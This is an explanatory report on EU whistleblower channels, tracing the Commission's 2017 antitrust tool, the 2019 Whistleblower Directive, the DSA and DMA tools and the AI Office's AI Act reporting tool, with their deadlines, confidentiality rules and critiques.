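# The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool and the DSA and DMA channels before it

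## The 2017 antitrust tool and the 2019 Whistleblower Directive

The AI Office's whistleblower tool is an online channel through which people who work with AI providers can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission opened it on 24 November 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025). Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises certain AI systems and general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can all report anonymously (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026).

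By then, the Commission had run an anonymous whistleblower tool for competition cases for more than eight years. It took the new channel's deadlines and confidentiality rules from the Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 EU law.

### Why regulators want insiders

A regulator mostly sees what a company chooses to show it. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive, people who work for a company, or deal with it through their work, are often the first to know about a breach, but fear of retaliation often keeps them quiet. Retaliation here means any harm a person suffers because they reported, such as dismissal, a lawsuit or exclusion from a platform.

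A channel can reduce the fear by hiding the reporter's identity. An anonymous report hides it even from the authority that receives the report, while with a confidential report the authority knows the name but keeps it from everyone else. Hinck and van den Boom (2025), in *Closing information gaps in DMA enforcement*, call these full and partial anonymity and examine the drawbacks of each.

Anonymity is the safest option for the reporter. It also means the authority has nobody to shield from reprisals, as long as it does not know who the informant is. Later, however, officials cannot easily check how the informant knows what the report alleges, and they have to justify relying on it. The accused company cannot confront its accuser, which weakens its rights of defence. The reporter also has to judge how much detail to give, because the authority cannot verify a claim with too little detail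 and opens no investigation, while too much detail identifies the reporter. For example, if four people attended a meeting that the report describes, the company has four suspects.

Confidentiality makes verification easier because officials know who the informant is and can judge the source for themselves. It helps the accused less, since the authority still has to redact whatever would identify the informant, and it creates a new risk that the name will leak from inside the authority. The Commission nonetheless encourages competition informants to identify themselves to officials. Its guidance page, *Whistleblowers and Informants*, says that giving a name, position and contact details makes a statement more credible and official action more likely, and that informants can still ask officials to keep their identity from others.

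### The competition tool

The Commission opened its anonymous competition tool on 16 March 2017, according to its press release, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Antitrust* (2017). The tool let individuals report cartels (secret agreements between competitors to fix prices or rig bids) and other antitrust breaches, such as the unfair exclusion of a rival.

An outside company runs the service as an intermediary between the informant and the Commission. The informant writes a message in the company's encryption tool and receives a passcode. The tool alerts the Commission, and officials can reply with questions. The informant uses the passcode to log back in and answer them. This encrypted mailbox, usually called a secure inbox, partly solves the verification problem, because officials can test an account by asking for more information without learning the informant's identity. The company passes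 on only the content of the messages and withholds technical data, such as an IP address, that could identify the sender.

Only a rough figure is available for how much people use the tool. In January 2023 the Commission extended it to mergers and State aid (government support for companies), and the announcement in the European Commission's *Daily News* (2023) mentioned "a steady stream of around 100 messages per year". Hinck and van den Boom give the number as approximately 100 reports a year. The difference between messages and reports matters a little because an informant can write several times through the secure inbox. The Commission did not explain whether it counts follow-ups, so 100 messages may come from fewer than 100 people.

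Even less information is available about results. The same announcement credited the tool with quicker detection and with contributing to successful investigations, but it named no case and gave no total. Hinck and van den Boom found no public statistics on how many reports produced results. The best concrete example comes from Germany, whose competition authority already ran a similar system. It fined parts manufacturers EUR 75 million in 2015 after an anonymous tip, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU antitrust enforcement 2.0* (2017). One good tip can evidently justify handling many useless ones, but a single German case doesn't show how often that happens with the EU tool.

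The tool is naturally compared with leniency, the Commission's older way of getting inside information about cartels. Under leniency, a company that confesses to taking part in a cartel and hands over evidence escapes its fine or pays a smaller one. Writing days after the tool's launch, Stephan (2017) attributed the discovery of about two-thirds of all known cartels to leniency, and saw the tool as an attempt to correct the Commission's over-reliance on leniency.

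That reliance looks riskier if companies stop confessing. Hinck and van den Boom cite a 58% fall in leniency applications between 2015 and 2021 and say the tool was reportedly a response to it. The tool opened in 2017, so it could have been a response only to the early part of that fall. They take the figure from a background note by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and don't specify which jurisdictions it covers, so it may include applications to authorities other than the Commission.

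The tool was never likely to replace leniency, because the incentives are different. A leniency applicant may save itself a very large fine, while an employee who uses the tool gets only the prospect that the authorities will act. In *European Commission Launches Competition Law Anonymous Whistleblower Tool* (2017), Jones Day expected the tool to give employees more confidence but pointed to the lack of strong financial incentives. Britain, by contrast, then offered informants up to £100,000. But leniency only works where several companies have broken the law together and one of them gains by confessing. A dominant firm that squeezes out a rival on its own has no accomplice to report it, so a tip from an employee may be the only inside evidence available.

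Competition law also gives outsiders a formal role that the tool does not. A complainant with a close interest in a case can take part in the proceedings and submit views. It keeps those rights even if it asks the Commission to hide its identity from the company under investigation.

### What the Whistleblower Directive requires

The 2017 tool offered secrecy but no legal protection of its own. If an employer worked out who had sent a report, the employee depended on national law. *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026) counts only eight member states that had comprehensive whistleblower laws before the Directive set a common minimum of protection.

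Article 2 limits the Directive to breaches of EU laws listed in an annex, in ten areas including public procurement, product safety and data protection, plus breaches that harm the EU's finances or its internal market. Breaches of competition and State aid rules count as internal market breaches. Legislators can add laws to the annex, as they did with the Digital Markets Act, and reports of AI Act breaches were due to come under the Directive on 2 August 2026. Member states may cover more breaches in their own laws.

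The Directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work. They include employees, civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and the staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. People who helped make the report get protection too, as do colleagues and relatives who could suffer for it. The Directive does not cover ordinary customers or bystanders because, the European Parliament and Council reasoned, they do not depend on the company for a living and so have no work-related retaliation to fear.

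To be protected, a whistleblower must have had "reasonable grounds to believe", when reporting, that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. Someone who makes an honest mistake is still protected, and a reasonable suspicion is enough without proof. The whistleblower's motive is irrelevant. People who knowingly report false information are not protected, and member states must provide penalties for them.

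People can report in three ways:

- Internally, to their own organisation. Companies with 50 or more workers must have a channel for this. The channel must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement.
- Externally, to a national authority. The authority must also normally acknowledge the report within seven days. It has three months to give feedback, or six in duly justified cases.
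- Publicly, for instance through the press. The Directive protects this only under conditions. Either the person reported to an authority first and saw no appropriate action in time, or they reasonably believed that there was an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that an external report would bring retaliation, or that it had little chance of success.

Member states must encourage people to report internally first where that can work safely, but a reporter may go straight to the authority without losing protection. The duty to give feedback is also modest. The recipient only has to tell the reporter what action it plans or has taken, and why, so an authority can meet the deadline when its investigation has barely begun.

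Article 19 bans retaliation. Its non-exhaustive list of examples includes dismissal, demotion, pay cuts, bad references, harassment, blacklisting, early cancellation of a contract for goods or services, and psychiatric referrals. People whose reports meet the Directive's conditions do not breach a non-disclosure agreement by making them, and no employment contract can waive these rights.

Employees usually struggle most to prove that a dismissal was retaliation, and the Directive shifts part of that burden to the employer. The employee has to show that they reported and then suffered harm. The court must then presume that the report caused the harm, and the employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". Nowers and Terracol regard this as one of the Directive's most important innovations, but worry that under this wording an employer who can assemble some other reason for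 a dismissal may still win.

The Directive lets each member state decide whether its companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports and follow them up. Member states must still protect a person who reports anonymously and is later identified and punished, on the same conditions as anyone else. In its 2024 review of national laws, *Annexes to COM(2024)269*, the European Commission found that around half of the laws deal with anonymous reports, and that most of those require at least the authorities to accept them.

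### A law for member states, not for the Commission

The Whistleblower Directive is addressed only to member states (Article 29), which must pass their own laws to implement it. It defines the "competent authority" that must reply within seven days and give feedback within three months as a national authority, so these duties do not bind the Commission. The Commission applies the same deadlines and confidentiality rules to its own channels only voluntarily, and a whistleblower who uses one and hears nothing for a year cannot claim a breach of the Directive.

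Under Article 6(4) of the Directive, people who report to an EU institution qualify for protection against retaliation on the same terms as people who report to a national authority. The Commission therefore tells its competition informants that they may report to it directly, without first telling their employer. But enforcing that protection depends on national law. An employee in Milan who loses a job after reporting to the Commission would bring the case in an Italian court, under Italian law, and the Commission found in 2024 that some member states had not explicitly protected people who report to EU institutions.

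Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden met the 17 December 2021 deadline for those national laws. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against the other 24 member states. Every member state had a law by June 2024, according to the European Parliament's *Protecting whistle-blowers in the EU*. Agence Europe's *CJEU imposes financial penalties on five Member States* reports that on 6 March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Estonia, Germany, Hungary, Luxembourg and the Czech Republic to pay lump sums for the delay.

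The Commission's 2024 review found that several member states wrongly required people to report internally first, and that a few had laws that appeared to take the reporter's motive into account. Several had weakened the reversed burden of proof, in some cases by making the employee produce initial evidence of retaliation, which the court is supposed to presume. Several also added conditions that a reporter had to meet to avoid liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement. *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), a civil-society tracker from the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, judged that no member state fully complied by April 2026. By then the Commission had taken no enforcement action over the content of the laws, only over their lateness.

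The Directive gave the Commission until 17 December 2025 to evaluate how the law was working. The Commission called for evidence in August 2025, and more than half of the 74 submissions came from individual whistleblowers, many of whom described bad experiences. A public consultation followed from 28 January to 22 April 2026. Nowers and Terracol expected business groups to use the evaluation to seek an increase in the threshold for internal channels from 50 workers to 250. They argued for enforcing the existing text instead of reopening it.

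The Commission's evaluation of the Whistleblower Directive was still unfinished almost a year after the deadline. On 27 November 2026, experts from the 27 member states met in Brussels and discussed preliminary findings from the study on which the Commission will base the evaluation, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev* by the Slovenian anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije).

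## The DSA and DMA tools from April 2024 and what they produced

On 30 April 2024 the Commission opened two more whistleblower tools, one for the Digital Services Act (DSA) and one for the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The DSA covers illegal content and systemic risks online, and the DMA sets fair-competition duties for the most powerful digital platforms. The Commission said people could now report on these companies "without fear of reprisal", according to MLex's *Digital platforms whistleblower tools rolled out by EU Commission* (2024).

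The two tools work in almost the same way, but their users have different legal protection. The Commission has published results only for the DMA tool, which had received 152 submissions by April 2026. The Commission said some of them had started or helped investigations.

### Who can report, and about what

The DSA tool takes reports about very large online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. At the end of 2025 there were 22 such platforms and two such search engines, and WhatsApp joined them in January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission’s tasks* (2026). The DMA tool takes reports about gatekeepers, companies the Commission has designated because businesses depend on their platforms to reach users. In April 2026 there were seven: Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon,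 Apple, Booking, ByteDance (TikTok's owner), Meta and Microsoft.

Several companies fall under both laws, so the right tool depends on the practice. An employee who learns that Instagram recommends harmful posts to children should use the DSA tool. If the same employee learns that Meta combines people's Instagram and Facebook data without their consent, the DMA tool is the right one. Two official pages, the European Commission's *Securing the Digital Space* for the DSA and its *Whistleblower tool* for the DMA, give these examples:

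| | DSA tool | DMA tool |
|---|---|---|
| Practices to report | Content moderation; recommender systems, which choose what users see; advertising; poor handling of risks to fundamental rights, public security, health, elections or children | Favouring the gatekeeper's own services over those of its business users; using business users' non-public data; combining personal data without consent; parity clauses, which stop a business from offering better terms elsewhere |
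| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 10% of worldwide turnover |

Neither list is exhaustive. However, the DSA tool cannot help someone who only wants a deleted post restored, because the Commission deals with systemic problems and cannot intervene in individual moderation disputes.

Both tools are for individuals with inside information. On its DMA contact page, the European Commission mentions employees and former employees, and also wants to hear about "potential" gatekeepers that it has not yet designated. The DMA tool invites third parties too, according to Hinck and van den Boom. This matters because the people who see a gatekeeper's conduct most closely are often outsiders, such as app developers, advertisers or sellers whose income depends on its platform.

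### From a report to a fine

The informant uses an online form to explain their relationship to the company, describe the facts and upload any files. The Commission accepts internal reports, memos, emails, data and research, in any of the EU's 24 official languages. The informant then chooses whether to stay anonymous or leave contact details. Either way, officials can ask questions and give feedback through a secure inbox, as in the competition tool.

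The tool encrypts information in transit and in storage, and DataGuidance reports that independent parties certify its security. Encryption does not protect informants whose employers monitor their laptops, so the DMA tool also advises against using a work device, as Hinck and van den Boom note.

An informant's report can give officials grounds to suspect a breach. They can then open an investigation and gather evidence through requests for information, interviews and inspections. If they confirm the breach, they open proceedings in which the company can defend itself, and a decision against the company can lead to a fine. An informant may therefore help most by telling officials which documents to ask for.

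People can also go to national authorities. For the DSA, these are the Digital Services Coordinators, which enforce the law alongside the Commission. For the DMA, they are the national competition authorities.

### Different legal cover

Article 51 of the DMA adds the DMA to the Whistleblower Directive's annex of covered laws, and Article 43 applies the Directive to reports of DMA breaches. According to Hinck and van den Boom, the Commission's original proposal contained no whistleblower protection.

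The DMA's preamble adds that this protection does not depend on member states first passing new measures. That may not be enough in practice, because informants must enforce the protection under national law. If a country's whistleblower law lists the EU laws it covers and leaves out the DMA, an employee who loses their job may first have to persuade a judge that the protection applies. Hinck and van den Boom consider this arrangement too vague to give informants legal certainty.

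The DMA also has its own safeguard in Article 5(6), which forbids gatekeepers to stop businesses or consumers who use their platforms from raising breaches with the authorities. The preamble includes whistleblowers among these users. A gatekeeper that used a contract to silence a developer would therefore risk a DMA fine. But the article deals with obstructing a report and sets out no remedy for someone who suffers retaliation afterwards.

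The DSA has no equivalent of Article 51. The DMA's full title names the Whistleblower Directive among the laws it amends, while the DSA's title names only a directive from 2000 on electronic commerce. Someone who reports a DSA breach may still qualify for protection in other ways:

- The same conduct may also break a consumer or data protection law that the annex does list.
- A court might treat a DSA breach as an internal market breach, which the Directive covers, but the whistleblower would have to make that argument.
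- Some member states may have extended their own whistleblower laws to the DSA.
- An understandable mistake about whether the Directive covers the DSA need not be fatal, since reasonable grounds for the belief are enough.

These assurances are weaker than an entry in the annex, and the Commission's pages for the two tools do not explain the difference. The only legal framework cited on either page for the tool is Regulation 2018/1725, which governs how EU institutions handle personal data and does not protect anyone from dismissal. A DSA whistleblower who wants to report "without fear of reprisal" therefore depends mainly on staying unidentified.

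### How much people have used the tools

The Commission received 20 submissions through the DMA tool in 2024, according to its *Annual report on Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2025). The tool was open for eight months of that year, so the annual rate was about 30, less than a third of the roughly 100 messages a year that the competition tool receives.

Use then rose sharply. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied the first DMA review on 28 April 2026, put the total since May 2024 at 152 submissions, so 132 arrived after the end of 2024, in at most 16 months. That is at least eight a month, or about 100 a year, which is more than three times the 2024 rate and about the same as the competition tool's rate.

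It is impressive that the DMA tool matched the competition tool, because the DMA tool covers seven companies and the competition tool covers the whole economy. The total should still be read with care because, as with the competition tool, the Commission did not explain whether it counts follow-up messages. It also gave no breakdown by gatekeeper, by anonymous and named reports, or by employees and business users. It wrote that the quality of submissions had also improved, but did not explain how it judged this. A month later, the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), which covers 2025, did not mention the tool.

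No count of DSA reports appears to be public. The Commission's yearly account of its spending on DSA enforcement mentions the tool only as an IT cost. In 2024 it was part of a EUR 3.58 million item for databases, digital tools and IT systems, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2025)150* (2025). In 2025 its maintenance was part of a EUR 2.84 million item. Fees from the platforms, whose staff can use the tool to report them, cover this spending.

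### What the reports led to

In April 2026, the European Commission wrote that information from the DMA tool had "triggered or complemented investigations" into the gatekeeper concerned in "several instances". It named no company or case, and did not distinguish investigations that a report had started from those it had only helped.

By April 2026 the European Commission had opened seven proceedings against gatekeepers for breaking the DMA, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). It opened five of them on 25 March 2024, five weeks before the tool existed. The five include the only two that had led to fines by the time of the review: EUR 500 million for Apple, which had restricted app developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and EUR 200 million for Meta, which had made users choose between letting it combine their data and paying a subscription.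 Reports through the tool may have added evidence to both cases but cannot have started them.

That leaves two proceedings that a report could have triggered. The Commission opened one in June 2024 into Apple's terms for rival app stores, and the other in November 2025 into Google's demotion of some news publishers' pages in search results. The Commission may also have meant other kinds of inquiry, including early ones it never announced. No public evidence connects the tool to any particular case.

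Less is on record about what the DSA tool produced. The Commission had opened 19 formal DSA proceedings by the end of 2025 and imposed its first DSA fine, EUR 120 million on the social network X, in December 2025. As far as the available documents show, it has not publicly linked any of these steps to the tool.

This silence is only weak evidence that the tools have failed. If the Commission announced that a tip had led it to a particular Apple contract, Apple could look up who had access to that contract. Because anonymous evidence has weaknesses, it is also legally safer for officials to obtain the same facts through a request for information or an inspection and rely on those documents. A final decision could therefore leave out the informant even if there would have been no case without one.

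Secrecy justifies only some of the vagueness, though. The Commission published the figure of 152 without exposing anyone, and it could just as safely publish how many submissions it followed up and how many contributed to an investigation. Without those figures, outsiders have only the Commission's own favourable assessment, from a review that also concluded that the DMA was working.

### Is anonymity enough?

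Hinck and van den Boom studied the DMA tool in 2025, before the Commission published its total of 152. They welcomed the tool as a first step but argued that anonymity alone gives people too little reason to come forward.

Much of Hinck and van den Boom's criticism concerns uncertainty, and a shorter article on their research compares the tool to "a black hole". Informants cannot find out in advance how much evidence the Commission needs before it will act, when it will reply or whether they will learn the outcome. Article 27 of the DMA leaves follow-up entirely to the authorities' discretion, and the Directive's deadlines bind only national authorities.

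Informants also have little to gain from reporting a DMA breach. They get neither the role in proceedings that competition law gives complainants nor a reward comparable to leniency. Their only benefit is the chance that the Commission will make the gatekeeper change its behaviour.

Hinck and van den Boom's other main objection is that the Whistleblower Directive suits employees better than dependent businesses. They cite Epic Games, a game developer that fought Apple's App Store rules in court and cooperated with the authorities. Apple excluded Epic from the App Store, which they treat as retaliation. A developer excluded from the store loses access to iPhone users, while most of the Directive's examples of retaliation, such as withheld promotions and disciplinary measures, concern jobs. The Directive also focuses on individuals, although the victims of DMA breaches are mostly companies.

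Hinck and van den Boom think the Directive could still help against an open act like Apple's, because the company would have to prove it had another reason. It would help much less if a gatekeeper changed its search ranking or its terms for everyone. Google, for example, had to change how it treated rival price-comparison services after losing a competition case, and in their account the method it chose left the rivals that had complained worse off than before. But a change that affects a whole sector could be retaliation, an attempt to comply as cheaply as possible or an ordinary business decision, and a single complainant can hardly prove which. The reversed burden of proof doesn't solve this, since the company can point out that it treated everyone alike.

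The Epic case shows how much a business user can lose, but it is a poor test of the tool. Epic had confronted Apple publicly, so an anonymous channel could not have protected it. The tool is more relevant to a small developer that has never complained openly and could not survive exclusion.

Hinck and van den Boom predicted that the DMA tool would probably deliver less than its competition counterpart, but it now attracts about as many submissions. The Commission has not disclosed who sent them, so it is unclear whether small business users are coming forward. In the 2025 consultation for the DMA review, some respondents still feared retaliation if gatekeepers learned of their contacts with the Commission. Respondents also complained that third parties had no structured channel for reporting breaches, more than a year after the tool had opened, so either they did not know about it or they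 did not think it met the need.

### The case for discretion, and the proposed remedies

Speed is a good reason for the Commission to keep its discretion. Competition cases against large platforms took years, and the EU adopted the DMA partly to act faster. Hinck and van den Boom accept that formal rights for third parties would slow proceedings down, because officials would have to take statements, prepare non-confidential versions of the file and protect identities throughout. They also cite a Dutch study which found that most tips to competition authorities in the Netherlands are not worth investigating. A duty to investigate every tip would waste a lot of time.

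This argument is strong against giving every informant a role in the case, but much weaker against a duty to acknowledge reports and explain what happened to them. The Commission currently receives about two DMA submissions a week, so answering them by a deadline would hardly delay an investigation into Apple.

Hinck and van den Boom propose four changes:

- **Clearer procedures.** The Commission would publish what evidence it needs, when it will respond and how it protects informants who give their names. This is the cheapest of the four.
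- **A bigger role for national competition authorities.** They would act as a first point of contact, filter out weak reports and pass on the rest. Businesses may already know and trust them. The drawback is that an informant's name could reach a second institution, which adds to the risk of a leak.
- **Internal channels for business users.** Gatekeepers would have to accept complaints from the businesses on their platforms under the Directive's standards, perhaps through an outside operator. Businesses that feared reprisals could still go straight to the authorities.
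- **Rights in the proceedings.** Third parties would gain access to the file, a right to be heard and a right to appeal, as in competition cases. This would give informants the most and cost the Commission the most time.

The European Commission could publish clearer procedures immediately, and the DMA already allows people to report breaches to national authorities. Hinck and van den Boom expect that internal channels for business users would require a change to the DMA, and full procedural rights would probably need new legislation too. Both changes are unlikely for now, because the Commission concluded in its April 2026 review that the DMA did not need amending. It promised more transparency about its dialogue with gatekeepers, but the staff document set no deadlines for answering people who use the whistleblower tool.

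## The AI Office's tool at its launch in November 2025

The AI Office's tool opened almost 19 months after the DSA and DMA tools. Like them, it offers optional anonymity and a secure inbox. The main new features are deadlines for replies and a written confidentiality policy. Reporters still get no reward and no role in any case that follows.

### Who can report

The tool is for individuals with a professional link to an AI provider. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reproduces the Commission's examples: current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders, and members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory body. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns from inside AI companies, adds suppliers in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), based on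 its reading of the Whistleblower Directive. Suppliers might include a firm that a provider hires to test its model.

Ordinary chatbot users do not qualify, and neither do companies as such, including those that build products on another firm's model and may know a lot about its faults. The Commission published a separate complaints channel for these companies on 31 July 2026, but they have to give their names, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

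People outside the EU can also use the whistleblower tool, which matters because many of the leading AI companies are American. In its *Policy* pages, AIWI estimates that about 15,000 people work on frontier AI in the United States, some 5,000 of them in research and engineering. A Californian employee who reports to Brussels would normally get no EU protection against retaliation, even after August 2026. If the information shows that the company seriously misled its shareholders, the employee may qualify for protection under the whistleblower programme of the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). That requires a separate procedure, so AIWI advises people to see a lawyer before they report.

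### What they can report

At launch, the Commission asked for information about internal practices of AI model providers that might break the AI Act. The Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* lists them, and an insider could see breaches of several that are almost invisible from outside:

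- Providers must publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. An engineer who assembled the data would notice if the summary left out a large collection of pirated books.
- Providers of models with systemic risk, the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale, must keep them secure. Koivula and Koch use this duty as their example in a guide for potential whistleblowers that predates the tool. Someone on the security team might know that hundreds of colleagues could copy the model without approval.
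- Providers of these models must also evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. A tester would know if managers had released a model before the tests were finished.

The AI Office also supervises some AI systems, meaning the finished products that people use. At launch, its remit covered systems whose developer had also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models. If a start-up builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the tool. The AI Office's remit expanded in July 2026 to include AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

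The Commission also invited reports beyond what the AI Act covers, on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". But the AI Office cannot fine a company for damaging public trust unless the company has also broken the Act, so a reporter with a broader concern should try to connect it to a specific duty. That may be difficult when a company uses a powerful model only internally. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive would protect someone who reports risks that come solely from internal use.

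### One report from start to finish

Suppose an engineer works for a provider of a model with systemic risk. The company's test plan requires checking whether a new version helps users carry out cyberattacks. The engineer learns that managers skipped the check to meet a release date, and decides to report it anonymously.

According to Pingen, the AI Office has seven working days to confirm receipt of a report and fourteen to tell the reporter whether it is competent to handle the case. AIWI writes only "7 days" for the confirmation and gives no deadline for the decision on competence. The dates below use working days because Pingen's account is more specific. In calendar days, the first deadline would fall two days earlier and the second four.

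- Monday 12 January 2026: the engineer submits a description and the test plan, in any official EU language, and gets access to a secure inbox.
- By Wednesday 21 January: the AI Office confirms that it has received the report.
- By Friday 30 January: it tells the engineer whether the case falls within its powers.
- By 21 April: it explains what it has done or plans to do about the report. In exceptional cases it has until 21 July.

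The last two dates count three and six months from the confirmation, as the Directive does for companies' internal channels.

Between these dates, officials can ask questions through the inbox, such as which version of the model the plan covered, and the engineer can answer without giving a name. AIWI expects the AI Office may also send updates more often than it has to.

The AI Office's decision on whether it is competent to handle a report is useful because it shares enforcement with national authorities, and an insider may not know which of them supervises a product. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, the AI Office will tell people reporting on less powerful systems when a national authority is the better recipient. Without that step, someone could wait three months before learning that they had written to the wrong office.

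The feedback in April may be only that the AI Office has asked the company for documents. Even the July deadline in this example falls before 2 August 2026, when the Directive's protection against retaliation was due to begin, so the engineer's main safeguard throughout is secrecy.

### Who learns the reporter's name

The confidentiality policy matters most to people who identify themselves, or who reveal their identity by accident in a document or a message.

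According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive all reports, and the AI Office needs the whistleblower's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. The European Commission says on its page for the tool that the AI Office has written internal procedures to protect identities. AIWI regards the policy as a voluntary commitment to the confidentiality standards that the Directive imposes on national authorities, and calls this unprecedented for an EU-level body.

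Limiting the first readers to three reduces the risk of a leak. But these three are unlikely to investigate a large AI company alone, so at least the substance of a report has to reach technical experts and lawyers. Before giving their name, a reporter should therefore check whether "third parties" includes other Commission officials or only people outside the Commission.

Article 16 of the Directive, the model for the AI Office's policy, lets an authority disclose a whistleblower's identity without consent when a necessary and proportionate legal obligation requires it in a national investigation or court proceedings, including to safeguard the accused's rights of defence. The authority must normally warn the whistleblower first and explain why. The AI Office's promise of confidentiality may have the same exceptions, but this needs checking against its policy.

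The rights of defence are a practical concern for informants. Under the separate channel for companies that build on others' models, parties to a case can get access to the file, including documents that contain personal data, PPC Land reports. Those rules do not govern the whistleblower tool, but they illustrate why an informant who wants to be certain their identity won't be disclosed should stay anonymous.

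### What encryption cannot hide

The Commission promised "the highest level" of confidentiality and data protection through certified encryption, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). But encryption does not hide a report's contents once officials open it and act on it.

In the example, suppose only six people received the test plan. If the AI Office asks the company for that plan by its exact title, the company has six suspects. A file may also contain the name of the person who last saved it, or wording that differs slightly in each recipient's copy. Identification is a particular risk at AI companies, because specialised teams can be small and people in the industry often know one another.

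Officials can reduce this risk by asking for every test plan from the past year, so that the request does not point to one document. They need to know how many people had access to judge how broad the request should be, and the engineer can tell them through the secure inbox. The engineer could also describe the plan without uploading it, which is safer but gives officials less to check.

The way an insider copies a document can also reveal who they are. Koivula and Koch consider it generally safer to photograph the document with a personal phone, with its Wi-Fi off, than to take a screenshot on a work computer, which the employer might detect. They also warn that improperly removing or deleting files could weaken the whistleblower's legal protection or create new legal trouble.

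### Compared with the DSA and DMA tools

| | AI Act tool | DSA and DMA tools |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | People with a professional link to a provider | People with inside information; the DMA tool also takes third parties |
| Anonymous reports and secure inbox | Yes | Yes |
| Confirmation of receipt | Seven working days | No known deadline |
| Decision on competence | Fourteen working days | No known deadline |
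| Feedback | Three months, exceptionally six | No known deadline |
| Confidentiality | Standards modelled on the Directive | No comparable commitment, according to AIWI |
| Reward | None | None |
| Formal role in proceedings | None | None |

The deadlines address part of Hinck and van den Boom's criticism of the DMA tool, that informants do not know when they will hear back. There is some evidence that this matters to whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 whistleblowers picked at random from public lists of notable cases. Doubt that anyone would act on a report was a deterrent in at least 40% of the cases, and fear of retaliation was one in at least 43%. Silence from the AI Office would confirm that doubt, though a prompt reply cannot prove that the Office will act.

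The promise is voluntary, though, and the AI Office needs enough staff to keep it. Beri and Baker report complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. If the AI tool attracted about 100 reports a year, as the DMA tool recently did, its three recipients would have far fewer reports each to sort than the SEC's staff. But working out whether a company tested its model properly may take far longer than sorting the reports, and the number of recipients doesn't show how many investigators are available.

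Hinck and van den Boom also objected that nobody knew how much evidence the Commission needed before it would act on an anonymous report. AIWI tells insiders that they need only reasonable grounds, not definite proof. But that is the Directive's test for protecting a whistleblower, and an engineer cannot tell from it how much evidence the AI Office needs to open an investigation.

The lack of a reward is harder to assess. At least 87% of the 30 famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had moral motives, while the prospect of money from outside their organisation motivated only 17%. These figures are weak evidence that rewards matter little, because only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them. The sample also leaves out people who stayed silent, to whom rewards would make the most difference.

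The AI Office's tool pays informants no reward. Beri and Baker favour rewards, partly because a review of experiments found that money makes people more likely to report, though they acknowledge conflicting evidence on whether it also weakens moral motives. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Beri and Baker suggest a higher share for AI, where an insider may give up an unusually well-paid career. Even at the SEC's rates, a fine of EUR 15 million under the AI Act would earn the informant EUR 1.5 million to EUR 4.5 million.

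Beri and Baker also recommend that an AI whistleblower office advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a breach. Such an office could tell them whether they have reasonable cause to suspect one. The AI Office offers less. According to AIWI, it will advise people on the process and on whether its channel is the right one.

### AIWI's assessment

AIWI welcomed the tool on launch day as "excellent news". It described the channel as the first in the world dedicated to AI professionals and said it exceeded the standard of the DSA and DMA tools. The published deadlines and confidentiality rules support that comparison, at least on paper. However, AIWI also wrote that it could not verify the protections in practice and that the AI Office still had to prove it could enforce the law.

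AIWI's praise for the channel is informed but not independent, because AIWI helped to shape it. It had campaigned for a well-resourced "Whistleblower Mailbox" at the AI Office, and it advised on the channel's policies and communications while officials were drafting them. AIWI disclosed this role in its launch-day commentary. In *Engagement and Advocacy*, it notes that the finished channel matched several of its recommendations, including anonymous reporting, strict confidentiality and a dedicated team.

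Blueprint for Free Speech, another whistleblower support organisation that had campaigned for such a channel, also called the tool a world first. It added that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, did not meet the same standard. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), SB 53 bans retaliation against employees responsible for dealing with certain safety risks, and requires companies to give them an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates. The EU tool is stronger in being open to many more people and leading directly to a regulator, but was weaker in having no protection against retaliation at launch for reports about the AI Act as such.

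No independent critic appears to have published a detailed assessment of the AI tool. The legal press and law firms mostly described how it worked.

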